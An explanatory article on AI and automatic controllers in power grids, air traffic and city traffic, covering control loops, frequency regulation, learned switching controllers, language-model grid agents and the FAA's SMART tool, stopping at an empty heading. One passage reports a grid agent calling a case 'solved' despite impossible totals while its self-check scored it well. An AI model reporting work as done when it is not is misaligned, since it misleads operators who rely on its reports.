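# Networks of AI Controllers in Power Grids, Air Traffic and City Traffic: How They Work, How They Fail and How People Oversee Them

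## What the controllers do and how they are linked

Power grids, air traffic and city traffic are networks in which many controllers work at the same time. A controller is a device, program or person that measures a system and acts to keep it in a desired state. Examples include the relay that disconnects a damaged power line, the computer that switches a traffic light and the air traffic controller at a radar screen. No controller runs a whole network, but those in the same network act on the same wires, roads or airspace, so one controller's actions can disrupt another's.

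These networks are beginning to use AI to make forecasts, advise the operators (the people on duty who supervise the system) and, in places, act as a controller. Most of the large failures on record involved conventional automation and no AI. They are still useful evidence because an AI controller works within the same control loops and links, but they are not evidence about the errors that training can introduce.

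### The control loop

Every controller repeatedly takes a measurement, compares it with a target value, and acts to remove the difference. A person adjusting a shower does the same by hand. They feel that the water is too cold, turn the tap towards hot, then feel the water again and turn the tap a little further or a little back.

Delay makes this hard. Suppose the water is 10 degrees too cold and each second the bather corrects half of the error they feel. If the water reached the skin at once, the error would shrink to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and so on. If it takes three seconds to travel from tap to skin, the bather keeps turning towards hot because they still feel the old cold water, and by the fifth second the water leaving the tap is 12.5 degrees too hot. The bather then corrects the other way, and by the twelfth second it is 15 degrees too cold. The swings keep growing until the tap can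 turn no further.

Write e(n) for the error at the tap after n seconds, k for the fraction of the felt error that the bather corrects each second, and d for the delay in seconds. Then

e(n+1) = e(n) − k · e(n−d)

With no delay, the error dies away for any k between 0 and 2. With a delay of three seconds, it dies away only if k is below about 0.45. A bather who corrects a tenth of the error each second gets within one degree after 14 seconds and never overshoots. Delay therefore forces a controller to make smaller corrections, which take longer to remove the error. A controller tuned for a short delay can start to swing when the delay grows, even though nothing in the controller has broken.

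The bather also has to know which way to turn the tap for hotter water. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls this knowledge a process model, and says that any controller, human or automatic, needs some model of the thing it controls. If the model is wrong, the controller takes the wrong action even when its measurements are perfect. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. People carry the model in their heads and can revise it on the spot. An AI controller's model comes from its trained program, so it has some flexibility, but less than a person.

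### Four layers of time

Engineers arrange control loops in layers by speed, because a short circuit can wreck equipment in less than a second, while operators have a day to prepare for a heatwave forecast for the next day.

| Layer | Power grid | Air traffic | City streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds: protection | A relay detects a short circuit and a breaker disconnects the line in about a tenth of a second | None | A monitor in the signal cabinet detects two conflicting greens and switches the junction to flashing lights in about half a second |
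| Seconds: automatic regulation | Power plants raise or lower their output as the grid's frequency moves | On-board collision avoidance equipment computes a climb or descent for the pilots | A signal controller holds a green while cars keep arriving |
| Minutes: operators | An operator orders a plant to change its output or reroutes power | An air traffic controller gives a pilot a new heading or altitude | A traffic officer retimes the lights around a jam |
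| Hours to days: planning | A grid company schedules the next day's power plants | Planners spread flights over routes and departure times | A city authority prepares timing plans for rush hours and events |

Air traffic has an empty cell in the table because aircraft fly miles apart, so keeping them separated doesn't require reactions within milliseconds. (Computers inside an aircraft do react that fast, but they keep a single aircraft flying and do not manage traffic.) Air traffic planning also covers longer periods than the table suggests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes planning that starts years before a flight and narrows through days and hours to the instructions that pilots receive in the air.

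Planning determines what the faster layers have to work with. If the day-ahead schedule leaves too few power plants running, regulation cannot make up the missing power. The faster layers, in turn, give the slower ones time to act. No people appear at the top of the table because a fault that lasts half a second is over before an operator has read the first alarm. People can influence the response only through the settings they choose beforehand.

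Grid operators are also getting busier. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries, who reported that a more volatile power supply demands more active balancing work. They considered automation essential but worried about its reliability. A survey this small is only weak evidence, but its results match the reason grid companies usually give for wanting AI in the control room.

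### Four kinds of controller

The simplest controllers follow fixed rules. For example, an engineer sets a breaker to open if the current stays above a certain value for a certain time. Traffic lights on a fixed timetable are another example. Anyone can read the rules and know what the controller will do.

Other controllers optimise. They solve a mathematical problem afresh each time conditions change. For a grid with N power plants, where plant i produces power p(i) at a cost of c(i) per unit, the simplest version is:

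minimise c(1)p(1) + … + c(N)p(N), subject to p(1) + … + p(N) = demand, with every plant and every line within its limits

The solver returns the cheapest schedule that meets the conditions. Its weak point is the demand figure, because tomorrow's demand has to be forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the solver plans for the wrong level of demand. At Santee Cooper, a public power company in South Carolina, an error of one degree in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, its finance chief said in an article in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026).

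A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation. Nobody specifies in advance how it should respond to a given measurement, and Gazos and colleagues point out that it can be difficult even afterwards to understand how it got from input to output. But it can handle patterns too intricate for anyone to put into rules.

A language-model agent is a language model that plans steps and calls tools to reach a goal. If a power line is overloaded, the agent might propose several remedies, run each through a grid simulator, read the results and draft an order for the operator. It can take on requests that no engineer foresaw. But these steps take seconds or minutes, which is too slow for protection and for most regulation.

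Real systems mix these kinds. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes one in Beijing's Haidian district, where cameras and other sensors feed a large AI model. The model analyses traffic flow and queues and produces about 200 signal timing plans within 50 seconds. At a congested junction, the green light then lasts only one to 15 seconds longer. The word "agent" is a poor guide to what a system contains, because suppliers use it for all sorts of software, with or without a language model.

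### Advice and action

A controller advises when it suggests a step for a person to carry out, and acts when it issues a command that the machine carries out itself. The same program can do either, depending on where its output goes.

The clearest example of an AI system that advises is SMART, the planning system of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the software combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. The centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. A manager at Alaska Airlines, where dispatchers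 already use similar software, described it to OPB as "a decision-making aid" (*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026).

An AI tool can offer the operator several options instead of a single answer to accept or reject. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a high-voltage grid company, does this and presents evidence for and against each option. This is meant to keep operators from trusting the program too much or too little.

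Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes a set of cooperating programs that control traffic lights at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district. The programs detect congestion, work out new signal timings, send them to the lights and evaluate the result. Traffic officers used to watch the worst spots at rush hour and change the lights by hand when necessary. The programs now complete a round of inspection every 15 to 20 minutes.

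The distinction between advising and controlling is less clear than the definitions suggest. A grid company in Shenzhen uses an AI model to filter alarms before they reach the dispatchers who run the local network. According to Science and Technology Daily's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), the number of signals a dispatcher has to monitor fell from about 750 a day to fewer than 50. Under the definitions, the model only advises because it operates no switches, but dispatchers cannot act on an alarm they never see. Wrongly filtering out an alarm could do as much harm as a wrong command, and it would be harder to notice.

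By late 2026, AI in these networks mostly forecasts, plans and advises, and it takes little direct action on high-voltage grids or aircraft. SMART now covers all 22 of the FAA's en route centres, but the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer, meant to settle routes and departure times before flights leave. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that American utilities use AI to forecast demand and set maintenance priorities, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back other uses. When New York's regulator ordered grid companies in September to list every use of AI, it noted that the real extent "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported. AI has gone further in China, where the Shenzhen model also takes part in restoring power automatically after faults, though on 10-kilovolt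 local distribution equipment rather than the high-voltage grid. A platform launched in July handles forecasting and dispatch for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydro, wind and solar plants in Sichuan, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), which gives figures for the forecasting but does not say who approves the dispatch orders. AI most clearly acts on its own in city streets, but even there People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) still called Beijing's AI signal control a pilot in October.

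### Three ways to link controllers

Some controllers exchange messages, as the traffic signals in Chaoyang do. When cars are still queuing at one junction as its green light ends, the system adjusts the lights upstream to release traffic in batches. Messages can also pass between companies. Emerald AI, whose software connects grid companies with data centres, passes on requests to cut consumption. Utility Dive reports that the two sides agree beforehand how large, long and frequent the cuts may be. Messages help controllers coordinate, but they take time to arrive, and a controller acting on late information can overcorrect, as people do when a shower is slow to respond to the tap.

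Other controllers are linked because they take instructions from the same central coordinator. In air traffic, managers at the command centre adjust flight schedules and trajectories for the whole country, so two facilities may adapt to the same plan for a thunderstorm without ever discussing it. Virtual power plants work in a similar way. These software platforms pool car chargers, batteries and air conditioners so that a grid company can call on them as if they were one plant. In China, their adjustable capacity had reached about 20 gigawatts by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua. A central coordinator can prevent conflicts that the controllers below it could not detect on their own, but it can also send one mistake to all of them at once.

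The link that people most easily overlook is through the physical system that controllers share, where one controller's action changes what another measures. This requires no cable or common organisation. If two showers share a small water heater, one bather who turns up the hot water makes the other's shower run cold. The other then turns up the hot water too, and the first shower goes cold, although neither bather has made a mistake or knows that the other exists. Power plants are always linked in this way. The frequency of an alternating-current grid, 50 or 60 cycles per second, falls when consumption exceeds generation, and it is nearly the same everywhere on the connected grid. A plant that raises its output therefore changes the measurement at plants hundreds of kilometres away. On streets, the cars that one green light releases become the queue at the next, whether or not the two lights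 exchange data. A diagram of the communication lines will not show these links, and a test of one controller on its own will not reveal them.

### Coupling, cascades and common causes

Two basic terms in the study of such systems, tight coupling and complex interaction, come from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another so fast that people have little time to intervene. Perrow considered power grids a prime example. A loosely coupled system has slack. For example, a delayed flight can wait at the gate while someone decides what to do. In a complex interaction, components affect each other in unexpected sequences that people cannot observe or cannot immediately understand. Such interactions are more likely when one component serves several functions, because its failure disrupts all of them at once. Perrow argued that systems with both properties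 will occasionally have accidents, however careful their designers are.

Researchers who studied unusually reliable organisations disagreed, arguing that well-trained staff can run tightly coupled, complex systems safely. Gazos and colleagues note that this argument depends on human operators, so it cannot be assumed to hold for AI controllers. They suggest that a controller that adapts to changing conditions may loosen the coupling, but that each added controller brings interactions that are harder to foresee. They based this on a review of designs for microgrids, small local grids that can disconnect from the main one, where AI was still mostly at the research stage. Their prediction is reasonable, but it has yet to be tested against operating experience.

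A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each one makes the next more likely. When a power line disconnects, its current shifts to neighbouring lines. If one of them overloads, it disconnects too, and the remaining lines carry even more current. Tight coupling makes cascades dangerous because the next failure may come before anyone has dealt with the last.

In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason, without one bringing down another. A hundred traffic lights that take their data from one network will all lose it when that network goes down, however well each light works, and a hundred copies of one learned controller may all make the same error on the same unusual day. Slack between components can stop a cascade but does not protect against this kind of failure, and neither do spare copies of the same component. A backup that does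 not share the cause does help. *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary in The Beijing News on the Chaoyang lights, calls for such a backup. It warns that the lights rely heavily on sensors and network links, so the city needs a plan for people to take over and quickly return the junctions to conventional control.

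## Power grids: automatic control and what AI adds

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so power plants and batteries must supply, at every moment, what homes and factories draw plus what the lines lose as heat. If consumption exceeds supply, the spinning generators lose kinetic energy and slow down, and because their speed sets the grid's frequency, the frequency falls. If consumption is lower than supply, they speed up, as they did in 2024 when data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW) dropped off the grid. Equipment tolerates only small deviations from the normal 50 or 60 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). If the frequency falls too far, protection systems disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. If it keeps falling, they disconnect the power plants too.

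Any controller can measure the grid's frequency at the nearest socket, so power plants can all react to the same shortage without exchanging messages. Engineers based grid control on this long before AI.

### Frequency control after the loss of a plant

NERC (2012), which writes the reliability standards for North American grids, divides frequency control into four overlapping time windows. Governors at power plants react within seconds, and central regulation reacts within minutes. Operators then rebuild the reserves, and a slow correction keeps electric clocks on time.

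How fast the frequency falls before any of this takes effect depends on inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to keep spinning. If f is the frequency, ΔP the missing power and E the energy of motion in all the generators, then

rate of change of frequency = −f · ΔP / (2E)

If a 1,000 MW plant fails on a large 60 Hz grid whose generators store 600,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in their spinning mass, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 1,000 / (2 × 600,000) = 0.05 Hz per second. With half the spinning mass, it would fall twice as fast. Solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and have no spinning mass, so replacing turbines with them leaves the grid's controllers less time to respond, unless the electronics are programmed to react to frequency.

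A governor measures a turbine's speed and opens the steam or water valve when the speed drops. Most governors follow a rule known as droop:

extra output = rated output × (frequency drop / 60 Hz) / R

R is usually about 0.05, so a drop of 0.3 Hz makes a plant add a tenth of its rated output, if it has that much to spare. Governors don't try to bring the frequency all the way back to 60 Hz because no two meters agree exactly. If they did, and one plant's meter read 60.01 Hz while another's read 59.99 Hz, the first plant would keep closing its valve and the second would keep opening it, until one was at its minimum and the other at its maximum. Droop prevents this and makes plants share the change in output in proportion to their size. With droop, the frequency stops falling but stays low, because the governors hold their extra output only while it is low.

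Bringing it back is the job of central regulation. A large grid consists of areas, each with a control centre that balances its own supply and demand and trades agreed amounts of power with its neighbours. After a plant fails, governors across the whole grid respond, including those in areas that have lost nothing. To find out who should replace the missing power, each control centre computes its area control error (ACE) every few seconds:

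ACE = (actual − scheduled interchange) − 10B(actual − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the area's net export in MW, so extra imports count as negative. B is the frequency bias, which FERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard* defines as a setting that accounts for the area's own response to frequency. B is negative because output rises when frequency falls. Engineers quote it in MW per 0.1 Hz, which is why the equation includes a factor of 10.

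Suppose an area with a bias of −500 MW per 0.1 Hz loses a 1,000 MW plant. The frequency settles 0.02 Hz low and the area's imports rise by 900 MW. Its control centre gets

ACE = −900 − 10 × (−500) × (−0.02) = −900 − 100 = −1,000 MW

The 100 MW is what the area's own remaining plants and customers contributed when the frequency dropped. The other 900 MW came from the neighbours, whose combined bias, if they have set it correctly, is −4,500 MW per 0.1 Hz. For them,

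ACE = 900 − 10 × (−4,500) × (−0.02) = 900 − 900 = 0

So the area that lost the plant orders 1,000 MW more from its own plants, and its neighbours order no extra power. As the new power arrives, the frequency recovers, the governors withdraw the extra output they had triggered, and imports return to schedule. North American rules allow 15 minutes for this. Each control centre uses its own measurements to work out whose imbalance it was, without receiving any message about the failure.

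This calculation works only if the bias, B, is right. If the neighbours had set B at −4,000 instead of −4,500, their ACE would have been +100 MW, and their computers would have cut output by 100 MW while the grid was short of power. This is a small example of the faulty process model that Leveson warns about.

Nothing in this chain uses AI, but a learned controller would have to reproduce what it does. A program trained in one area and rewarded only for holding the frequency at 60 Hz might perform very well in a simulation of that area. On the real grid, it would respond to shortages in other areas as well as its own, and push the flows between areas off schedule.

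### Voltage and reactive power

Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) gives typical limits of 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value. Low voltage makes motors draw more current and overheat, and high voltage damages insulation.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power. In an alternating-current circuit, coils and capacitors take in energy during one part of each cycle and return it during another. On average this energy does no work, but the current that carries it takes up room in the wires. Engineers call the flow reactive power, to tell it apart from the active power that turns motors and heats homes. For a line between two points with voltages V1 and V2, and ignoring losses,

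P = V1 · V2 · sin δ / X  (active power)

Q = V1 · (V1 − V2 · cos δ) / X  (reactive power)

X is the line's reactance, which measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. The angle δ measures how far the voltage wave at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other. In normal operation δ is fairly small, so active power depends mainly on the angle and reactive power mainly on the difference in voltage between the two ends. Sending much reactive power over a long distance would require a larger voltage difference than the limits allow. Grid companies therefore have to manage reactive power close to where customers use it, using generators, banks of capacitors, large coils that absorb it, and transformers with an adjustable ratio.

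A rise in voltage can reinforce itself. Lightly loaded lines behave like capacitors and raise the voltage. If it climbs too far, protection systems disconnect power plants, and if those plants were absorbing reactive power, the voltage climbs further. A cascade of this sort blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

### The N-1 rule and what it costs

The cheapest way to run a grid would often be to load the best lines to their limit. The N-1 rule forbids this, because it requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. Suppose two lines connect a cheap power plant to a city, and each can carry 500 MW. Together they could carry 1,000 MW. But if one disconnects, its share moves to the other at once, so the operator may send only 500 MW over the pair. The city needs 800 MW and has to get the other 300 MW from a plant nearby. If the distant plant charges $20 per megawatt-hour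 and the local one $50, the rule raises the bill from $16,000 to $25,000 an hour. (Real lines can carry an overload for a few minutes, which gives operators some leeway.)

Control centres check the rule by simulation. A program starts from the state estimate, a picture of the grid's current condition computed from incomplete and noisy measurements. It then removes each line, transformer and plant in turn and recalculates the flows. A network with 186 lines needs 186 runs for the lines alone. Checking every pair of lines would take 17,205 runs, and protecting against the loss of any pair would leave far more capacity idle.

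The rule has two gaps. After one failure, the grid may be unable to withstand a second until operators have adjusted it, which can take half an hour. The rule also doesn't cover cases where a single cause disables several components at once.

### Optimal power flow, alone and with neighbours

The scheduling problem in the previous section minimised cost subject to only the simplest conditions on supply and lines. AC optimal power flow adds the physics of the network. A solver chooses each plant's output and voltage to minimise total cost while satisfying the power flow equations at every point and keeping every voltage and line flow within limits. The sines and products in those equations make the problem difficult, because a solver can stop at a schedule that no small change would improve even though a very different schedule would be cheaper.

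Neighbouring areas could save money by solving the problem together, but grid companies may be unwilling or unable to share their plants' costs and their customers' data. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) lets them solve it together without sharing this information. Each area solves its own part of the problem, and the areas exchange only a few numbers about the lines that connect them.

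Take two areas joined by one line. Exporting x MW costs area A 20x + 0.05x² dollars an hour, and importing it saves area B 50x − 0.05x². The best flow is 150 MW, where one more megawatt would cost A exactly what it would save B, $35. Neither area knows the other's formula. They start with a trial price of $30 and a trial flow z of zero, and repeat three steps:

1. A chooses the x that minimises 20x + 0.05x² − price · x + (ρ/2)(x − z)².
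2. B chooses the x that minimises −50x + 0.05x² + price · x + (ρ/2)(x − z)².
3. Both set z to the average of the two answers, and raise the price by ρ/2 times B's answer minus A's.

The term with ρ penalises answers far from the last trial flow, which keeps the two from jumping about. With ρ = 0.1 the exchange runs like this:

| Round | A offers (MW) | B requests (MW) | New price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
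| 1 | 50 | 100 | 32.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 125 | 33.75 |
| 3 | 125 | 137.5 | 34.38 |
| 4 | 137.5 | 143.75 | 34.69 |

The gap halves each round and is below 1 MW by the seventh. On a real grid, the areas would exchange voltages and angles at the border as well as flows. Every round waits for the slowest area, and one stale or false number distorts both areas' calculations. The standard convergence proof also assumes a simpler kind of problem than AC optimal power flow. The method often converges in simulation anyway, but a grid company would want a fallback schedule in case it doesn't.

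### Learned controllers that switch the network

When a line is close to overloading, an operator can pay one plant to produce less and another to produce more, which is called redispatch. The operator can also reroute the current. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Line switching disconnects or reconnects a whole line. Bus splitting happens inside a substation, where lines, plants and loads connect to metal bars called busbars. When everything is connected to one busbar, the substation is a single node of the network. Moving some connections to a second busbar splits the substation into two nodes and changes how the current flows. Both methods cost almost nothing compared with redispatch, yet grid companies make little use of them.

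One reason is the number of possibilities. For a substation with two busbars, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, give the number of arrangements as

2^(lines + generators + loads − 1) − 2^(generators + loads) − 1

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 possible configurations. A single large substation can have more than 65,000, and what helps at one substation depends on the settings at the others. Existing solvers can't search all the combinations on a realistic grid in the time available, so operators rely on experience.

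One obvious approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions in a simulator, receives a score after each one, and adjusts itself to score higher. From 2019 to 2023, the French grid company RTE ran a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants submitted learned controllers that had to keep a simulated grid running in five-minute steps. Later rounds added attacks on lines and more renewable power. The 2021 round, whose theme was trust, required controllers to warn a human operator when they predicted that they would lose control.

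The competitions produced many ideas, but these were hard to compare because entrants chose their own measurements and usually a very small set of actions. Marchesini and colleagues, a group from universities, RTE and other grid companies, built the RL2Grid benchmark to standardize those choices. It has 39 basic tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. The controller changes how the network is connected in 32 of the tasks and changes the output of power plants in the other seven. Some grids include maintenance, batteries, or an "opponent" that disconnects random lines without warning. A line also disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than two time steps. A run ends when the grid cannot meet demand or breaks into separate pieces.

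The score is the share of one month that the grid survives. The table gives results for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that adjusts its choice of actions directly. In the first three score columns, PPO chooses among the 50 switching actions that did best in advance tests. "Idle" adds a hand-written rule to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. "Recovery" adds a rule to return the grid to its original layout, step by step, whenever the lines are below that level.

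| Grid | PPO alone | PPO + idle | PPO + recovery | PPO changing plant output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 36, with opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118, maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 118, with opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On the smallest grid, PPO with a simple rule lasts almost the whole month. On the larger grids, PPO, DQN and SAC all last nine days at most, even with a rule. PPO alone lasts about two days there at best, while SAC alone lasts more than four on the 118-substation grid with maintenance only. Most of the improvement comes from rules that operators could have written without machine learning. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that doing nothing in calm periods works better than restoring the layout, but their scores support this only for the 14-substation grid. On the larger grids,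 restoring the layout works better for all three algorithms.

To make the controller safer, the researchers trained a version of PPO with penalties for overloaded lines, unmet demand and a broken-up grid. It failed to control even the 14-substation grid and overloaded lines more severely than the versions without the penalties. The researchers suspect that the penalties made the task too hard to learn.

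These scores are for standard algorithms with 48 hours to collect experience, so they don't show the limit of what learned controllers can do. The strongest competition entries combined learning with simulation and many hand-written rules. The benchmark is easier than a real grid. Real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of nodes, the benchmark's data are synthetic, and its random disconnections are a milder test than the N-1 rule, which covers the failure of any single component. The benchmark may be harsher in one respect, because real operators act to prevent an overload long before a line would disconnect.

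### Language-model agents and the solvers they call

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about power grids but are bad at calculating how power flows through them. Rojas and colleagues gave three 2026 models the full data of standard test networks, with loads and plant settings slightly changed so that memorised answers wouldn't help, and asked for voltages and flows. On a 14-node network, GPT-5.5's line flows were off by about 3 MW on average. On a 118-node network they were off by 99 MW, and the power flowing into and out of each node differed by 83 MW on average. When the same model could call pandapower, an open-source power flow solver, the flow errors almost disappeared. The solver did the arithmetic in that case, but the test shows that the model passed on its results intact.

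Systems for grid work therefore split the job. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with five parts, presented as an exploration and not a finished product. The first part reads the network and lists violations, such as overloaded lines, voltages out of range and nodes without power. The second, a language model, plans a remedy. It is instructed to try switches first, then batteries, and to cut customers' demand only as a last resort. The third carries out the plan on a simulated copy of the network, and a solver recalculates the flows. The fourth, a validator, undoes the plan if the network is no better off. If violations remain, the planner tries again. The fifth writes an explanation.

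The researchers tested six models as the planner in seven scenarios, using networks of 30, 15 and 69 nodes with up to 29 violations at once. Four of the models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cleared every violation in every scenario. The two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, succeeded 63% and 44% of the time, respectively. The fastest model took under six seconds on average, and the large ones took more than 16.

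The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the planner could place batteries at any nodes, up to a fixed number, which no operator on shift can do. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models only with one another and left the comparison with conventional optimisers for later.

GridDebugAgent, which Rojas and colleagues built, did far worse at a similar job. It uses GPT-4o, an older model, and can adjust generators, switch lines and cut demand. It fully repaired 17 of 39 test cases and reduced total violations from 497 to 237. GPT-4o alone, with one attempt and no solver, repaired three. GridDebugAgent's repair rate fell from 62% on a 14-node network to 46% on 30 nodes and 23% on 57, partly because it ran out of permitted steps. Its results don't contradict those of the system described above, because the two used different models, faults and remedies. But success on a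 small network is weak evidence of success on a grid with thousands of nodes.

GridMind (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) is meant for analysis, not repair. An engineer types a request in ordinary English, such as to raise the load at one node and solve the case again. The language model selects the necessary calculations, runs them in pandapower and explains the results. All six models tested solved the optimal power flow problem for the 118-node network every time.

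The models' answers differed more on which line failures would be most dangerous. Five models listed the same five lines, with a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced one of those lines with another and reported a worst overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues attributed this to differences between the models, and had no reference answer to check against. The solver calculated every overload figure, but the language model's choice of which cases to rank and how to rank them changed the answer.

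In a sample run in the same paper, the agent reported that it had solved the 118-node case, with total demand of 4,242 MW and total generation of 3,868 MW. That is impossible on a network with no outside supply, because generation has to cover demand and losses. The system's own quality check still gave the solution 7.2 out of 10. The agent's report did note the gap of 373.6 MW and suggested that the totals might follow different conventions, but an operator in a hurry might have missed this after reading that the case was solved.

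For such cases, Rojas and colleagues propose reporting a number only if it comes from a trusted tool and passes an explicit check. This rule stops a model from inventing numbers. It helps less when the model gives the solver the wrong problem, since the solver will correctly compute the effect of disconnecting a line even if it is the wrong line. In their tests on a simpler task, scheduling electric car charging, the agent passed every request to the solver correctly on all 20 days. They list real-time control and the coordination of protection systems among the open problems. An agent that could operate real switches would also need checks on its actions that the language model cannot override.

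### What grid companies are trying

The best-documented use of language-model agents in a grid company is for paperwork at CAISO, which runs most of California's high-voltage grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Plant and line owners must ask before they take equipment out of service, and a mistake in a request can leave operators with a wrong picture of the grid. According to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing them takes around 40 hours of staff time.

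CAISO's AI tool for managing outages began as a pilot. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, wrote for CAISO that the tool would only advise and that operators would make the final decision. At that stage it mostly found relevant documents and passages. One of the people behind it told Latitude Media, in *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, that "we're not really doing predictions here". By the summer of 2026 the system was in daily use. Each night its agents go through more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, compare them with past ones and flag anomalies for reviewers. Another agent monitors critical outages as conditions change.

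Khuhro works for OATI, the company that supplies the software, and gives no figure for how many bad requests the agents miss. Asked how to test for missed events, a panel of developers and users recommended comparing results with older methods and using a human reviewer as the second line of defence. That defence weakens if reviewers start reading only the requests the agents have flagged, a problem the alarm filter in Shenzhen shares. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi presents a tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States that helps operators interpret alarms. It runs on a local AI model, so sensitive grid data can stay on the premises.

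The US government's larger effort is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme involving all 17 of its national laboratories. DOE says one aim is to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. PNNL (2026), the Pacific Northwest laboratory, describes a planned national AI platform for grid operators. The laboratories intend to train it on control-room data, past disturbances and stress tests, and operators will then try it out for planning, forecasting and decisions. One of the laboratory's technical leads says operators sometimes have as little as three hours to make important decisions in the electricity market. On that timescale, the platform would support planning and operators' decisions, well above the layers where governors and protection systems work.

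Brookhaven Lab leads a second project, with $14.2 million over three years, to build a "foundation model" for the grid, a large model that can serve many tasks. Con Edison, the New York Power Authority and other grid companies are taking part. The goal is to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or more than 11,000 a second, mainly to plan for new loads such as data centres. The AI would do the calculations itself, whereas GridMind leaves them to a solver. This can make sense for planning, where engineers could use the fast model to pick out the few hundred worst scenarios and rerun those on a conventional solver. That check would catch false alarms, but it would miss any dangerous scenario that the model wrongly rated as safe, because the scenario would never reach the solver.

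## Air traffic: how people and machines keep aircraft apart

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart. Away from airports, the usual standard is 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Either one is enough, so a jet may pass directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher.

Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour) each close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. They would meet in 19 seconds from 5 miles apart and in five minutes from 80 miles apart. In those five minutes, an air traffic controller has to notice the conflict, choose a solution, radio a pilot, hear the instruction read back, and wait for the aircraft to turn or climb.

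AI is now used in flow management, the layer that plans traffic hours ahead. In the two faster layers, air traffic controllers' instructions and onboard collision avoidance, AI is still mostly at the research stage.

### Flow management

Flow managers keep airports and stretches of airspace from receiving more aircraft than they can handle. Suppose an airport can land 60 flights an hour, airlines have scheduled 60 an hour, and thunderstorms cut capacity to 40 an hour for three hours. By the end of the storm, 60 flights are waiting to land. If they have already taken off, they have to circle, which burns fuel and crowds the surrounding airspace. Flow managers therefore hold flights at their departure gates. EUROCONTROL, which manages flows for most of Europe, gives each affected flight a 15-minute window in which to take off.

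The calculation needs good forecasts of weather, capacity and demand. In the United States, these data sit in separate systems, and staff often have to work with many screens and spreadsheets, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told OPB that none of its facilities could see the whole national airspace "in a unified way". SMART, the planning software, is supposed to fix this and to predict congestion up to months ahead. The FAA is buying it from Air Space Intelligence as part of a 12-year, $875 million contract.

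Early results are limited. Ryan reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between its launch around Washington's three airports on September 21 and the FAA's statement of November 10, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and these results don't show what the software recommends when storms close several large airports at once.

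Some members of Congress wanted more testing. One sceptic, Don Beyer, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA announced the nationwide expansion 50 days after the launch, without addressing their questions about testing and training.

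Mistakes in flow management mostly cause delays, as when a flight-plan computer failed in Britain in 2023. They affect safety less directly. If a forecast is wrong and too many aircraft arrive in one place, the air traffic controller there has less time to think about each one.

### An exam for machine air traffic controllers

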